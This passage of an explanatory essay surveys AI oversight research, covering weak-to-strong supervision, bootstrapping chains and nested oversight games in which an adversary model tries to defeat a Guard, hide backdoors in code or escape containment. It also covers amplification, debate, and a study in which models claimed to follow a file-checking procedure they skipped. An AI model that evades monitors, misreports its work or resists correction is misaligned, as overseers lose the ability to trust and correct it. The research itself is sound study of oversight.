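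The procedure works only if the strong model already has the desired concept and the supervisor's version resembles that concept more than any other. The second condition holds in the pirate experiment because even a poor imitation of a pirate is recognisable as one. The second condition fails in the export job, where the assistant turned "change nothing customers see" into "keep all the tests passing". The assistant's version most closely matches the wrong concept, and a stronger model would carry out that concept more competently.

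### Wishes with no trace in pretraining

Most of these experiments use tasks that a strong model may already be able to do. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining data probably contained questions like those in their language tests. On seven of those tasks, they also tested the models without training them, giving them five correctly answered examples in the prompt. For the largest models, this worked about as well as full training did on many of the tasks. The models may therefore have needed the labels for little more than identifying the task.

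In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a student's ability to beat its weak supervisor depends on pretraining. They used hundreds of saved versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo as students. Versions from early in pretraining failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones succeeded after a fairly sharp transition. In the paper's theory, a student that starts from random weights can't learn a hard concept even from correct labels, whereas a pretrained student starts close enough to the concept for weak labels to move it closer, until the supervisor's bias prevents further progress. This requires, among other conditions, that the main patterns in the pretraining data line up with the concept the labels are meant to teach.

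A student can outperform its weak supervisor without having seen the correct labels. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a vision model that had learned from unlabeled images, and the student clearly outperformed AlexNet. But the student needed internal features that separated the categories.

General values probably meet this condition, but a particular request may not. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test designed to fail, in which the principal prefers any poem that mentions the sun. Llama 70B had to judge which of two poems was better by its own sense of quality, without outside labels, and it did no better than chance.

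Llama can surely tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but it had no information about whether this principal cared about that. Weak labels could supply that information, and the student could learn from them despite random errors. But if the supervisor wrongly believes that the principal likes poems about the sea, the student has no reason to doubt it. Pretraining can help a student correct a supervisor's mistakes about film history or harm, but not mistakes about one person's private taste.

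A student may also learn the wrong concept because it is more prominent. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that draw out a model's knowledge without labels, or with labels only for easy cases. All of them did worse when the data had a conspicuous feature unrelated to the truth, and they were often overconfident on normative questions. Combining several predictors helped with some of these features but didn't solve the problem. The paper warns that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has correct labels to check against.

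A model trained on human writing has a prominent concept of what a person would say. That concept matches human labels perfectly, including the wrong ones, while the concept of what the person wants matches only the labels they judged correctly. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but those students had not learned to predict small language models' mistakes during pretraining. Future models will have had a great deal of practice at predicting human mistakes, so the results may be too optimistic about human supervision, even if the student isn't trying to deceive anyone.

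When two concepts both fit a supervisor's labels, more labels from that supervisor can't distinguish them, but a single reliable judgement can if it covers a case where the concepts imply different labels. In the export job, the engineer could provide such a judgement by rejecting a version that passes every test but lacks the column. A student that gave this judgement more weight than the supervisor's labels could rule out "the tests pass" as the standard, however many labels had supported it.

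## Do many small steps of supervision lose less than one large step?

When a supervisor is much weaker than its student, its labels may teach the student very little. In the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, students learned much more from supervisors close to their own size. One proposed remedy is *bootstrapping*, in which people align a model slightly stronger than themselves, use it to align a stronger one, and so on.

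Dividing the capability gap between a supervisor and the AI it supervises into smaller steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that a single step across the whole gap fails 40% of the time, and a company divides the gap into ten equal steps with independent failures. The ten steps are more reliable than the single step only if each fails less than about 5% of the time, so the outcome depends on how quickly the failure rate falls as the gap narrows.

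| How the failure rate falls | Failure rate per step | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of the gap | 0.4% | 96% |
| In proportion to the gap | 4% | 66% |
| Never below 10% | 10% | 35% |

The single step succeeds 60% of the time. Ten steps do much better if the failure rate per step falls faster than the gap, but worse if each step carries a substantial risk however narrow the gap. Both cases follow from the survival formula (1 − ε)ᵏ, where the failure rate per step, ε, depends on the number of steps, k.

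### Chains of students

Burns and colleagues replaced one large step of supervision in chess with three smaller ones, using two models of intermediate size. Each model's answers became the next model's training labels. With this bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising as the student model grew, whereas it levelled off with direct supervision.

In preliminary tests, bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. On those tasks, a wider gap between supervisor and student had not reduced the share recovered, so smaller steps had little room to improve the results. Burns and colleagues think bootstrapping is worth investigating but warn that this simple form won't be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

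In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar chain, in which each student, once aligned, evaluates the next. They didn't test the chain, but their experiments with GPT-2 models on science questions suggest why the size of a step might matter. Combining several copies of the smallest model raised the supervisor's accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%. The next larger student gained 1.9 percentage points from the better labels, the one after that gained 1.2, and the largest gained nothing.

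A more recent chess experiment did find gains from a longer chain. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) started with a 0.6-billion-parameter model that solved 6.9% of the puzzles and worked up to a 14-billion-parameter one. In one version, a small network used the teacher's internal activations to predict whether each of the teacher's moves was right, and the student trained only on the moves most likely to be right.

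| How the 14-billion model was taught | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Directly by the 0.6-billion model | 38.1% |
| Through a chain | 39.1% |
| Directly by the 0.6-billion model, with filtering | 44.1% |
| Directly by an 8-billion model, with filtering | 46.1% |
| Through a chain, with filtering | 48.2% |
| With the same number of correct answers | 40.0% |

The chain alone added one point, and filtering alone added six. Training the filter required correct answers to other puzzles, so the filtered chain had information about the truth that didn't come from the first teacher. The filter also chose useful puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles it had selected for the direct method but replaced the teacher's moves with correct ones, the student still solved 43.6%. This helps explain how filtered weak labels could beat correct answers to randomly chosen puzzles.

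A similar filter for intent would need examples where people already know what the principal wanted. Those examples would also have to resemble the new work, because the filters became less reliable on a different kind of task.

In mathematics, chains made the results slightly worse. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train only their smallest model, which had 0.5 billion parameters. Larger models then learned from it by *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher scores each word or part of a word by how likely the teacher would be to write it. In the chains, each student became the teacher of the next larger model.

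| Final student | Taught directly by the smallest model | Taught through a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14 billion | 77.7% | 76.8% |

The losses were small, but all eight chains did worse than direct teaching, including three that used a different training objective, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. This happened even though the intermediate teachers were better at maths than the first one. A 1.5-billion-parameter model taught by the smallest model scored 53.0%, compared with the smallest model's 39.8%, but was a worse teacher for the 3-billion-parameter model than the smallest model was.

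### What an intermediate model can add

The data processing inequality may explain the losses in maths. Only the smallest model had been rewarded for correct solutions, so anything later models gained from that training had to come through that model. An intermediate model could add knowledge from its own pretraining, but the larger student, which came from the same family, probably had most of that knowledge already. The extra step could therefore lose information from the first teacher without adding much that the student lacked.

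Bao and colleagues suggest that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it offers new capabilities, and that each stage may narrow what is passed to the next. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also considers complementary knowledge in weak-to-strong training. A student that is 60% accurate might reach 75% with a supervisor that is only 70% accurate, if each knows things the other doesn't.

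An intermediate model can also help without adding new information, by making the supervision easier to learn from. This may explain the results of the original chess chain, where large students learned little from very weak labels but each smaller step worked well.

These experiments measure ability at chess or maths. Somerstep and colleagues tested something closer to a request by teaching a model to talk like a pirate. A weak model taught GPT-3.5, which then taught GPT-4o-mini. The table compares this chain with refinement, their method in which the strong model rewrites the answers before training on them. Scores are out of 10, on a set of factual questions.

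| First supervisor | Content, refinement | Content, chain | Pirate style, refinement | Pirate style, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.33 | 3.79 | 7.99 | 8.42 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.07 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 8.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.07 | 3.12 | 7.85 | 7.87 |
| Falcon 7B | 7.58 | 2.88 | 5.70 | 4.49 |

With three of the four supervisors, the chain preserved the pirate style the principal wanted at least as well as refinement did. But it also passed on the first supervisor's factual errors, and Somerstep and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping gives only some protection against them.

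### Small steps through changing data

Researchers have studied the same trade-off in *gradual domain adaptation*, where the data change from step to step but the model doesn't get stronger. For example, a model trained to classify old yearbook portraits might have to classify modern ones. It labels a slightly newer batch of portraits, trains on those labels, and repeats this until it reaches modern portraits.

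*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) shows that adapting a model in small steps can work where adapting it in one large step fails completely. In the paper's setting, adapting directly across two or more steps' worth of change can leave the model with 0% accuracy, while adapting gradually over T steps multiplies the original error by at most exp(cT), for some constant c. But the paper also gives an example in which the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

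Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a less pessimistic limit, in which the errors from successive steps add up instead of multiplying. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the final error is at most

ε₀ + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT),

where ε₀ is the original error, Δ is the average change in the data per step and n is the number of examples per step. The second term is the total distance travelled, which doesn't grow if the extra stops lie on the direct route. The third grows because each step learns from a limited sample, and the fourth shrinks because more steps bring more data in total. The limit therefore implies that some number of steps is best.

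In experiments on altered images, *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* (2021) found that, with the total amount of training fixed, more steps improved ordinary self-training up to a point, after which accuracy fell rapidly. The paper suggests that errors may have accumulated or that each step may have had too little training. A company that divides a fixed budget among more generations of supervisors could face both problems.

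### Oversight as a contest

Bootstrapping experiments usually involve a supervisor that makes honest mistakes and a student that isn't trying to exploit them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies a more hostile case. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which people then trust to oversee an even stronger one. The paper treats each step as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and an adversary, the Houdini, that tries to defeat oversight.

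They rate the players with *Elo scores*, a system from chess in which the difference between two scores predicts who will win. A Guard with score G beats a Houdini with score H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard wins 50% of the time when the scores are equal, about 9% when it is 400 points behind, and about 91% when it is 400 points ahead.

Each model has a *general Elo* from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and two *domain Elos* for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Engels and colleagues assume that domain Elo depends on general Elo in three stages. Below some general Elo, a model can't play the game and its domain Elo stays flat. Above that level, domain Elo rises in a straight line, then levels off once extra ability no longer helps, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. When they checked this pattern on a simple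 counting game, it fitted fairly well, with some deviations among weaker models.

They then tested four oversight games. The last column gives their estimate of the success rate of nested oversight, with the best number of steps, if the final Houdini's general Elo were 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
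|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find a hidden opponent in a group | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | Both improve, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a role-played scenario | Overseers improve, adversaries stay about level | 9.4% |

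Debate's much better figure is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. In Backdoor Code, stronger adversaries won more often because more of their programs worked, not because they hid the behaviour better.

### The best number of steps

To model nested oversight, Engels and colleagues divide the general Elo gap into n equal steps and multiply the Guard's chances of winning each one. When both sides gain one domain point for each general point, the result is

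P(n) = [1 + 10^((D − A + A/n)/400)]⁻ⁿ.

Here A is the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and D is the gap between their domain scores. If A is 800 and D is 400, the final Houdini is 400 points better at the game than the first Guard, but a Houdini with the same general ability as that Guard would be 400 points worse than the Guard.

| Steps | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning all steps |
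|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Four steps are best, and 20 are about as bad as one. Dividing the gap further helps less and less because a Guard loses 9% of the time even to a Houdini of equal general ability. Each additional step also adds another chance to lose.

If the game favours the Guard much more strongly, the best number of steps approaches A × ln 10 / 400, where A is the general gap. For a gap of 800, this is about 4.6 steps, and a wider gap requires more.

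A single step is best when the Houdini is at least as good at the game as a Guard of equal general ability, again assuming both slopes are 1. Suppose both gaps are 400 points. With one step, the Guard wins 9% of the time. With two steps, it wins each 24% of the time, so it wins both only 6% of the time. Smaller steps can't raise the Guard's chance per step above 50%, so adding more steps soon lowers the overall chance of success.

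One step is also best if the first Guard has reached the upper plateau, because a smarter Guard wouldn't improve oversight. In Backdoor Code, where adversaries gain more from general ability than overseers do, two steps are best for medium gaps, but one is best for large gaps. In the other three games, the best number of steps rises with the gap.

Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if people have to repeat the whole process over many generations of AI systems. If each round has a 10% chance of permanent failure, the chance that people are still in control falls below half after seven rounds.

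### How far the estimates can be trusted

Engels and colleagues measured single games and calculated the results for chains from them. They did not run a chain in which a model passed one test and then served as the next overseer. They ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, with models that are now old. Those models' general scores spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so even the estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations that assume the fitted lines continue without levelling off.

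The adversaries were ordinary models prompted to act as adversaries. A model trained to defeat oversight might be harder to catch. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this and note that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

A Guard can also win a game without passing on intent. The calculation assumes that each win produces a stronger model that people can trust to oversee the next one, but detecting hidden behaviour in a program prevents some harm without producing such a model. Even an honest, harmless model could misunderstand the principal. In the export job, every overseer could correctly report that the code contains no hidden behaviour while the customer's column is still missing. Researchers could test for this loss by giving the first layer a private request and checking how much of it each later layer can recover.

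### When steps depend on one another

Multiplying the chances is correct only if winning one step doesn't change the chance of winning the next. The general rule for three steps is

P(all) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2).

In the four-step example, each step succeeds 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time if the steps fail independently. If they don't, the chain's success rate can be very different. It is 76% if all four steps always fail together, and only 4% if no two steps ever fail together, because the four 24% failure rates then add up to 96%.

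If every generation relies on the same method of oversight, the steps may succeed or fail together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess whether the next is safe, in the hope that a small gap in ability keeps the task manageable. The paper warns that agents' errors may be correlated because they share weights, training processes and data. For given success rates at each step, this correlation makes the whole chain more likely to succeed. But it also means that four favourable assessments may be little better evidence than one, since the same mistake could have produced all four.

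Dependence between steps could also lower the chance of success. A new overseer might pass its test while interpreting the principal's wishes slightly too narrowly, which would make it worse at judging its successor. An adversary might also learn from how overseers caught earlier ones. If each success lowered the next step's chance by five percentage points, starting from 76%, the four-step chain would succeed 22% of the time. If the chance instead rose five points at each step because overseers learned from earlier rounds, the chain would succeed 48% of the time.

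It also matters whether people notice a failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes a visible failure, in which the agents find no way to align their successor, from an assessment that looks convincing but contains an undetected error. After a visible failure, people can stop or try again. If they noticed every failure in the four-step example and could make one independent second attempt at each step, the chance of success would rise from 33% to 79%. If they miss an error, they have no reason to try again, and the faulty model goes on to help assess the next one.

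## What reaches the human when AI systems break up and judge the work?

People can correct an error in a chain of AI supervisors only if somebody notices it. Several proposals therefore keep a person at the top to judge the work, and use AI systems to break up work that is too long or technical for anyone to judge whole. The person then sees subquestions, summaries or arguments instead of the work itself, so their judgment depends heavily on what those leave out.

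### A person with many assistants

*Iterated amplification* is a way to train a model, X, on questions that a person, H, can't answer alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. H breaks a hard question into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of X answer the subquestions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
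4. X trains to give that final answer directly.

At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help. Once X has learned to answer simple questions, H and the copies of X can answer slightly harder ones together, and X then learns from those answers.

H's values affect the first and third steps. To compare two designs for a transit system, H might ask how useful each would be, what each would cost and what could go wrong. Copies of X can answer those questions, but H decides how to weigh the benefits against the costs and which risks are acceptable. Nobody writes these values down as an objective, so X has to learn them from the combined answers.

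H is too slow to answer all the questions needed for training, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H's decisions. H′ and X together produce X's training data.

| Part | What it sees | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| H | The question, small pieces of the background material and the subanswers | Subquestions and a final answer |
| H′ | Records of H's decisions, then new questions and subanswers | Imitations of H's decisions |
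| X | All the background material and, in training, only questions with final answers | Answers without the steps |

If H′ misjudges what H would have said, X learns from the mistake as though H had made it. Training also discards the subquestions, so X may learn to reach its answers in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because working through the pieces separately can be very inefficient, but it also means that X may not follow the procedure H approved.

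*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which, as an additional safeguard, a person inspects the model itself whenever it changes.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. A hard-coded program replaced the human, H. The model being trained, X, learned almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. X needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to break up a question, while the model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them. A small amount of guidance from H can therefore steer a lot of training, at least when the task can be divided by a simple rule.

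The errors could have built up quickly. In one task, X had to apply a scrambling rule up to 63 times. H's program split this into two runs of half the length, and both had to be right. If X adds a fresh error 1% of the time at each level, its accuracy after d levels is

0.99^(2ᵈ − 1),

which is 97% after two levels, 86% after four and 53% after six. With a fresh error rate of 0.1%, it would still be 94% after six. In the experiment, X was always less accurate than the overseer it imitated, and the overseer was slightly less accurate at each level than X had been at the level below.

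Two features of the program helped limit the errors. It could get correct answers to basic questions about the material directly, without going through X. When the subanswers were inconsistent, it returned a question mark instead of a guess. The same two advantages, access to the source and gaps that the receiver can see, help a relay. Someone comparing transit designs has no such supply of correct answers, and two mistaken subanswers may be consistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments don't show whether people can break up real tasks.

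### An incomplete list of checks

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related scheme, *recursive reward modelling*, in which people judge finished work instead of helping to produce it. A first agent, A₁, learns from a person's unaided feedback. A₁ then helps the person evaluate a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. A₂ helps evaluate A₃, and so on. The scheme relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce.

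For example, a person training an AI to write fantasy novels would take far too long to read each one in full. An AI assistant could summarise the plot and character development, check the grammar and comment on the prose. The person would first train the assistant on these smaller tasks by scoring its work, then use its help to score the novel.

If the person reads only the assistant's report, the data processing inequality implies that their score can contain no more information about the novel than the report does. If the last chapter contradicts the first and the report doesn't mention it, the person will score the novel as if it were consistent. Reading those two chapters would reveal the contradiction, but the person would need a reason to choose them.

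Leike and colleagues expect the person to do a smaller share of the evaluation at each level and to leave more of the details to AI systems. They also point out that the list of things to evaluate has to be complete. If the list omits an aspect of the work, training may push that aspect in any direction.

In the export job, the engineer's assistants might report whether the code is fast, passes the tests and is easy to read. All three reports could be accurate even if the customer's column is missing. A model trained on such reports would learn to disregard columns that no test checks.

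Leike and colleagues suggest using *critique* to find the omissions. One agent proposes how to divide up the evaluation, and another looks for aspects that the proposal has left out. They compare this to logical statements of the form

∃x ∀y φ(x,y),

which means that there is some x for which φ holds whatever y is. Here x is the work, y is the assistant's contribution and φ is the person's judgement. In other words, the work should satisfy the person whatever the assistant brings up. Each further agent adds another "there is" or "for all", and logicians can express very hard problems with a few of these.

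The comparison assumes that the assistant always finds the most damaging y. A real critic can miss it, particularly if it shares the blind spots of the agent it criticises. A critic with the engineer's original message could notice that none of the three checks is about customers, but it would need some record of who uses the export to find out that a customer reads that column.

### Do the errors shrink or grow?

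Leike and colleagues leave open whether a small mistake in one agent leads to a larger one in the next. A simple model shows what is at stake. Let eₙ be the share of X's judgements that are wrong after n rounds. Imperfect imitation adds new errors at a rate δ per round, and r is the number of errors in the next round for each error in this one. Then

eₙ₊₁ = r × eₙ + δ.

If r is below 1, the errors settle at δ/(1 − r); otherwise they keep growing. The results below assume no errors at the start and δ = 2%.

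| r | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 4% | Stays at 4% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 13% | Levels off at 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | Grows steadily |
| 1.2 | 15% | 52% | Grows faster and faster |

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the amplification paper, has argued in effect that r can be kept below 1. In each round, the overseer is a person working with many copies of the current model, and together they should be a little more capable than the student they check. Because the gap stays small, people have to preserve alignment from one round to the next rather than instil it in a very powerful system all at once.

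Christiano also thinks that rough alignment can improve by itself if the model is *corrigible*, meaning that it helps people find and correct its faults. A corrigible model that slightly misunderstands its overseer can still predict that the overseer would want the misunderstanding fixed, so it would tend to build a successor that understands the overseer better. Christiano compares this to a basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom wherever it starts.

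Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI alignment since the early 2000s, sees severe difficulties in Christiano's scheme. A model that imitates a person imperfectly may differ from that person in ways that become important when many copies work together. Assistants who each see one small piece of a problem may be unable to do thinking that takes one person months with the whole problem in view. A learner powerful enough to imitate people well might also develop goals of its own during training. He argues more generally that Christiano's answer to each objection makes another objection worse, so no single version of the scheme answers them all.

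*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* treats the basin as an abstract picture of engineers testing a design, understanding its problems and fixing them. Corrigibility matters here because a model without it would have reasons to interfere. If that is right, a corrigible model only allows the correction, and the engineers still have to find the fault. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that many partly learned goals give an AI system a reason to avoid further changes. For example, a model that has learned to care too much about speed might resist a correction because it would expect a slower export afterward. The paper proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into one that accepts updates without reducing performance.

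Neither Christiano's argument nor Yudkowsky's includes a measurement of r, which probably varies by error. An arithmetic slip should have a low r, because another copy can redo the sum. If every copy of the model takes "customers won't notice" to mean "the tests pass", r for that error is about 1. The person at the top could still catch it, but only if it appears in a subquestion or a report.

### An argument with an error that nobody can find

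In *debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Each debater therefore has an incentive to reveal what the other has left out, unlike the assistants in amplification, which answer their subquestions independently.

A debate can narrow a long argument down to a very short part for the judge to check. Suppose one debater presents a 1,024-step calculation with one mistake. The opponent says which half the mistake is in, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has to check only one step.

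This works only if the opponent knows where the mistake is. In an *obfuscated argument*, the conclusion is wrong but neither debater can locate the faulty step. An opponent who picks a step at random will choose a sound one 1,023 times out of 1,024. The judge will check it, find nothing wrong and side with the false conclusion.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) cites two mathematical studies of debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The 2024 study gives guarantees for "doubly-efficient" debate, and the 2025 study analyzes when debate stays reliable despite obfuscated arguments. In the 2025 protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, one system breaks a claim into parts and the other assigns a probability to each part, so the second system can express doubt without having to find the mistake. Under the protocol's assumptions, an honest debater can win with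 about as much computation as its opponent uses.

One of those assumptions is that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities. The 1,024-step argument may well violate it. One faulty step in an unknown place lowers the average confidence in each step by only a tenth of a percentage point, yet it makes the conclusion wrong. People could require debaters to use arguments that are less sensitive to such small differences, but some true claims may have no such argument.

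### When the judge already knows the AI's answer

Debate looks good in some experiments partly because researchers compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for a randomly assigned answer that is right half of the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such experiments, including one by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

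An AI system usually gives the answer it considers best rather than arguing for a random one. Researchers call this *open consultancy*, and a judge who simply accepts the answer will often be right. When Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges, debate had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy. Debate helped when the stronger model was wrong and hurt when it was right. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which any oversight scheme had outperformed open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

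They ran two studies of their own, using two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The participants knew that the AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Its actual accuracy was 75%.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to the model. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers. In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions to look into, written by GPT-4.

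| Study | Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | People on their own | 55% |
| First | After talking to the model | 69% |
| First | After reading both arguments and talking to the model | 73% |
| Second | GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| Second | GPT-4's answer, its research questions and online research | 73% |
| Second | Online research without any AI (10 people) | 73% |

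Someone who accepted every answer from the AI system would have scored 75%, more than the average in any of these groups. In the first study, people who had read both arguments did do better on the questions the model got wrong. This is encouraging because a supervisor is most useful on those questions, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance. The second study found no such benefit from the research questions.

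In the second study, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even in the group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people treated support for any of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion.

In one of the questions, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed in only one word. GPT-4 suggested six things to look into, and two of them were about wording that both translations shared. Checking that wording would give no information about which translation was better, but finding that GPT-4 was right about it could easily make its whole answer seem more trustworthy. Experts thought only about 40% of all the suggested questions were likely to help.

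Recchia and colleagues also looked at 72 conversations from the first study in which people gave the right answer although the model had originally got it wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways, or both. People would have far fewer clues if a model's mistakes were consistent with each other.

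These results weaken an earlier, more hopeful finding. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people using a language model outperformed both people working alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse if they exchanged more than one message with the model. People may have answered what they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That is a sensible way to use a model with gaps in its knowledge, but it will help less as models come to know more.

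The second study suggests that an overseer may be more useful without seeing the AI system's answer first. The ten people who worked without AI were right 73% of the time. If their errors were independent of GPT-4's, they would agree with it on about 62% of questions and be right on 89% of those. Their disagreements would mark the other 38% for a closer look. A reviewer who adopts GPT-4's answers matches its accuracy but marks nothing. The ten also varied much more than the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106, and two scored 50% and 58%. With so few people, this is only a hint that seeing the answer first makes reviewers more alike.

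### Behaviour that leaves no trace in the text

A judge who reads an AI system's account of its work also depends on how well the account reflects the work. Let B be what the system did, Y the text it wrote and V the judge's verdict. If the judge has nothing but the text, then B → Y → V is a Markov chain, and

I(B;V) ≤ I(B;Y).

The judge can't learn more about the behaviour than the text contains, so it can't tell from "all tests pass" that a column is missing if no test checks for it.

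In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) makes the stronger claim that no person or AI system could ever detect from text alone whether a model followed the procedure it was given. The *compliance gap* is the share of sessions in which a model says it followed the procedure, minus the share in which it did. In the main experiment, six models were told to check 50 files one by one, but also had a tool that could process many files at once. The table gives the percentage of files they read individually under two of the four wordings Shin tried.

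| Model | "Check these files" (default) | "Do NOT batch read" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% |

In the default condition, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions but never followed it. This is a serious problem for a supervisor who believes what the model writes. However, explicitly banning batch reading almost completely fixed the problem in four of the six models, and in another test a single reminder fixed it in all 30 sessions. All of these models are also old now.

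The proof of the stronger claim doesn't work. Let B be 1 if the model followed the procedure and 0 if it didn't. Shin defines the gap in the theorem as the part of the behaviour that the text can't predict,

D = B − E[B|Y],

where E[B|Y] is the probability, given the text, that the model followed the procedure. Shin then assumes that D is independent of Y. It follows at once that nobody can learn anything about D from the text, but only because the assumption already says so.

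The assumption also rules out most real cases. Suppose models write either detailed notes or a short summary, equally often, and that they followed the procedure in 80% of the sessions with notes and 20% of those with summaries. A reader who knows these rates can judge correctly 80% of the time, and the text carries 0.28 bits about the behaviour. Here D is 0.2 or −0.8 after notes and 0.8 or −0.2 after a summary, so it isn't independent of the text. For a yes/no behaviour, D can be independent of the text only if the text carries no information about the behaviour or determines it completely. The theorem doesn't apply to the cases in between, but the ordinary data processing inequality covers all of them.

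Shin also asked nine people to read the text of 29 sessions and classify each as genuine, partial or false compliance. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. They agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The raters did badly, but the text may still have contained clues. Random guessing among three categories would miss all 15 only about once in 440 tries, so the raters probably all tended to suspect the models. People who distrust every session will recognise no honest ones, however informative the text is. Language models did better, with average scores of 40% to 53% and a best score of 60%. However, a judge that called every session compliant would have scored 52%, because 15 of the 29 were. With so few sessions, we can't infer much from either result about how many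 bits the text carried.

According to a second theorem in the paper, a gap is inevitable if training rewards only text. Such a reward can't distinguish between two behaviours that lead to the same text, but this leaves a model as free to follow the procedure as to skip it. To prove there will be a gap, the paper must also assume that models will take the shortcut. In Shin's tests, they took it far more often in some tasks than in others. They recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when told to, but they masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time.

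Shin's practical advice holds up better than the theorems. The software that runs a model's tools can keep a log of every call, which the model doesn't write. A simple program that read these logs identified compliance with at least 95% accuracy. The log gives the judge a second path from B to V that doesn't pass through the model's own account. Planted errors can do something similar for the text. If a report mentions an error hidden in the thirty-first file, that is evidence that something read the file.

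A log shows only what a model did, so a judge also needs to know what the model should have done. A reviewer who had a complete record of the export job, but only the assistant's instruction to check it against, would find nothing wrong.

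## What survives when models learn from models for many generations?

A model trained on another model's outputs often has no original instruction or log to check them against. It infers what kind of source would produce those outputs, relying on its prior assumptions where the examples are ambiguous. It may then produce training examples for its own successor. Over many generations, the models' assumptions can replace the original message.

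### Learners who share a default

In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed such chains to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last, a process known as *iterated learning*. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, restate the result. All the learners share a *prior*, p(h), which is the probability they give each hypothesis h before seeing any data. Each learner then does three things:

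1. It receives data d from the previous learner.
2. It picks a hypothesis with probability p(h|d), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(d|h) × p(h).
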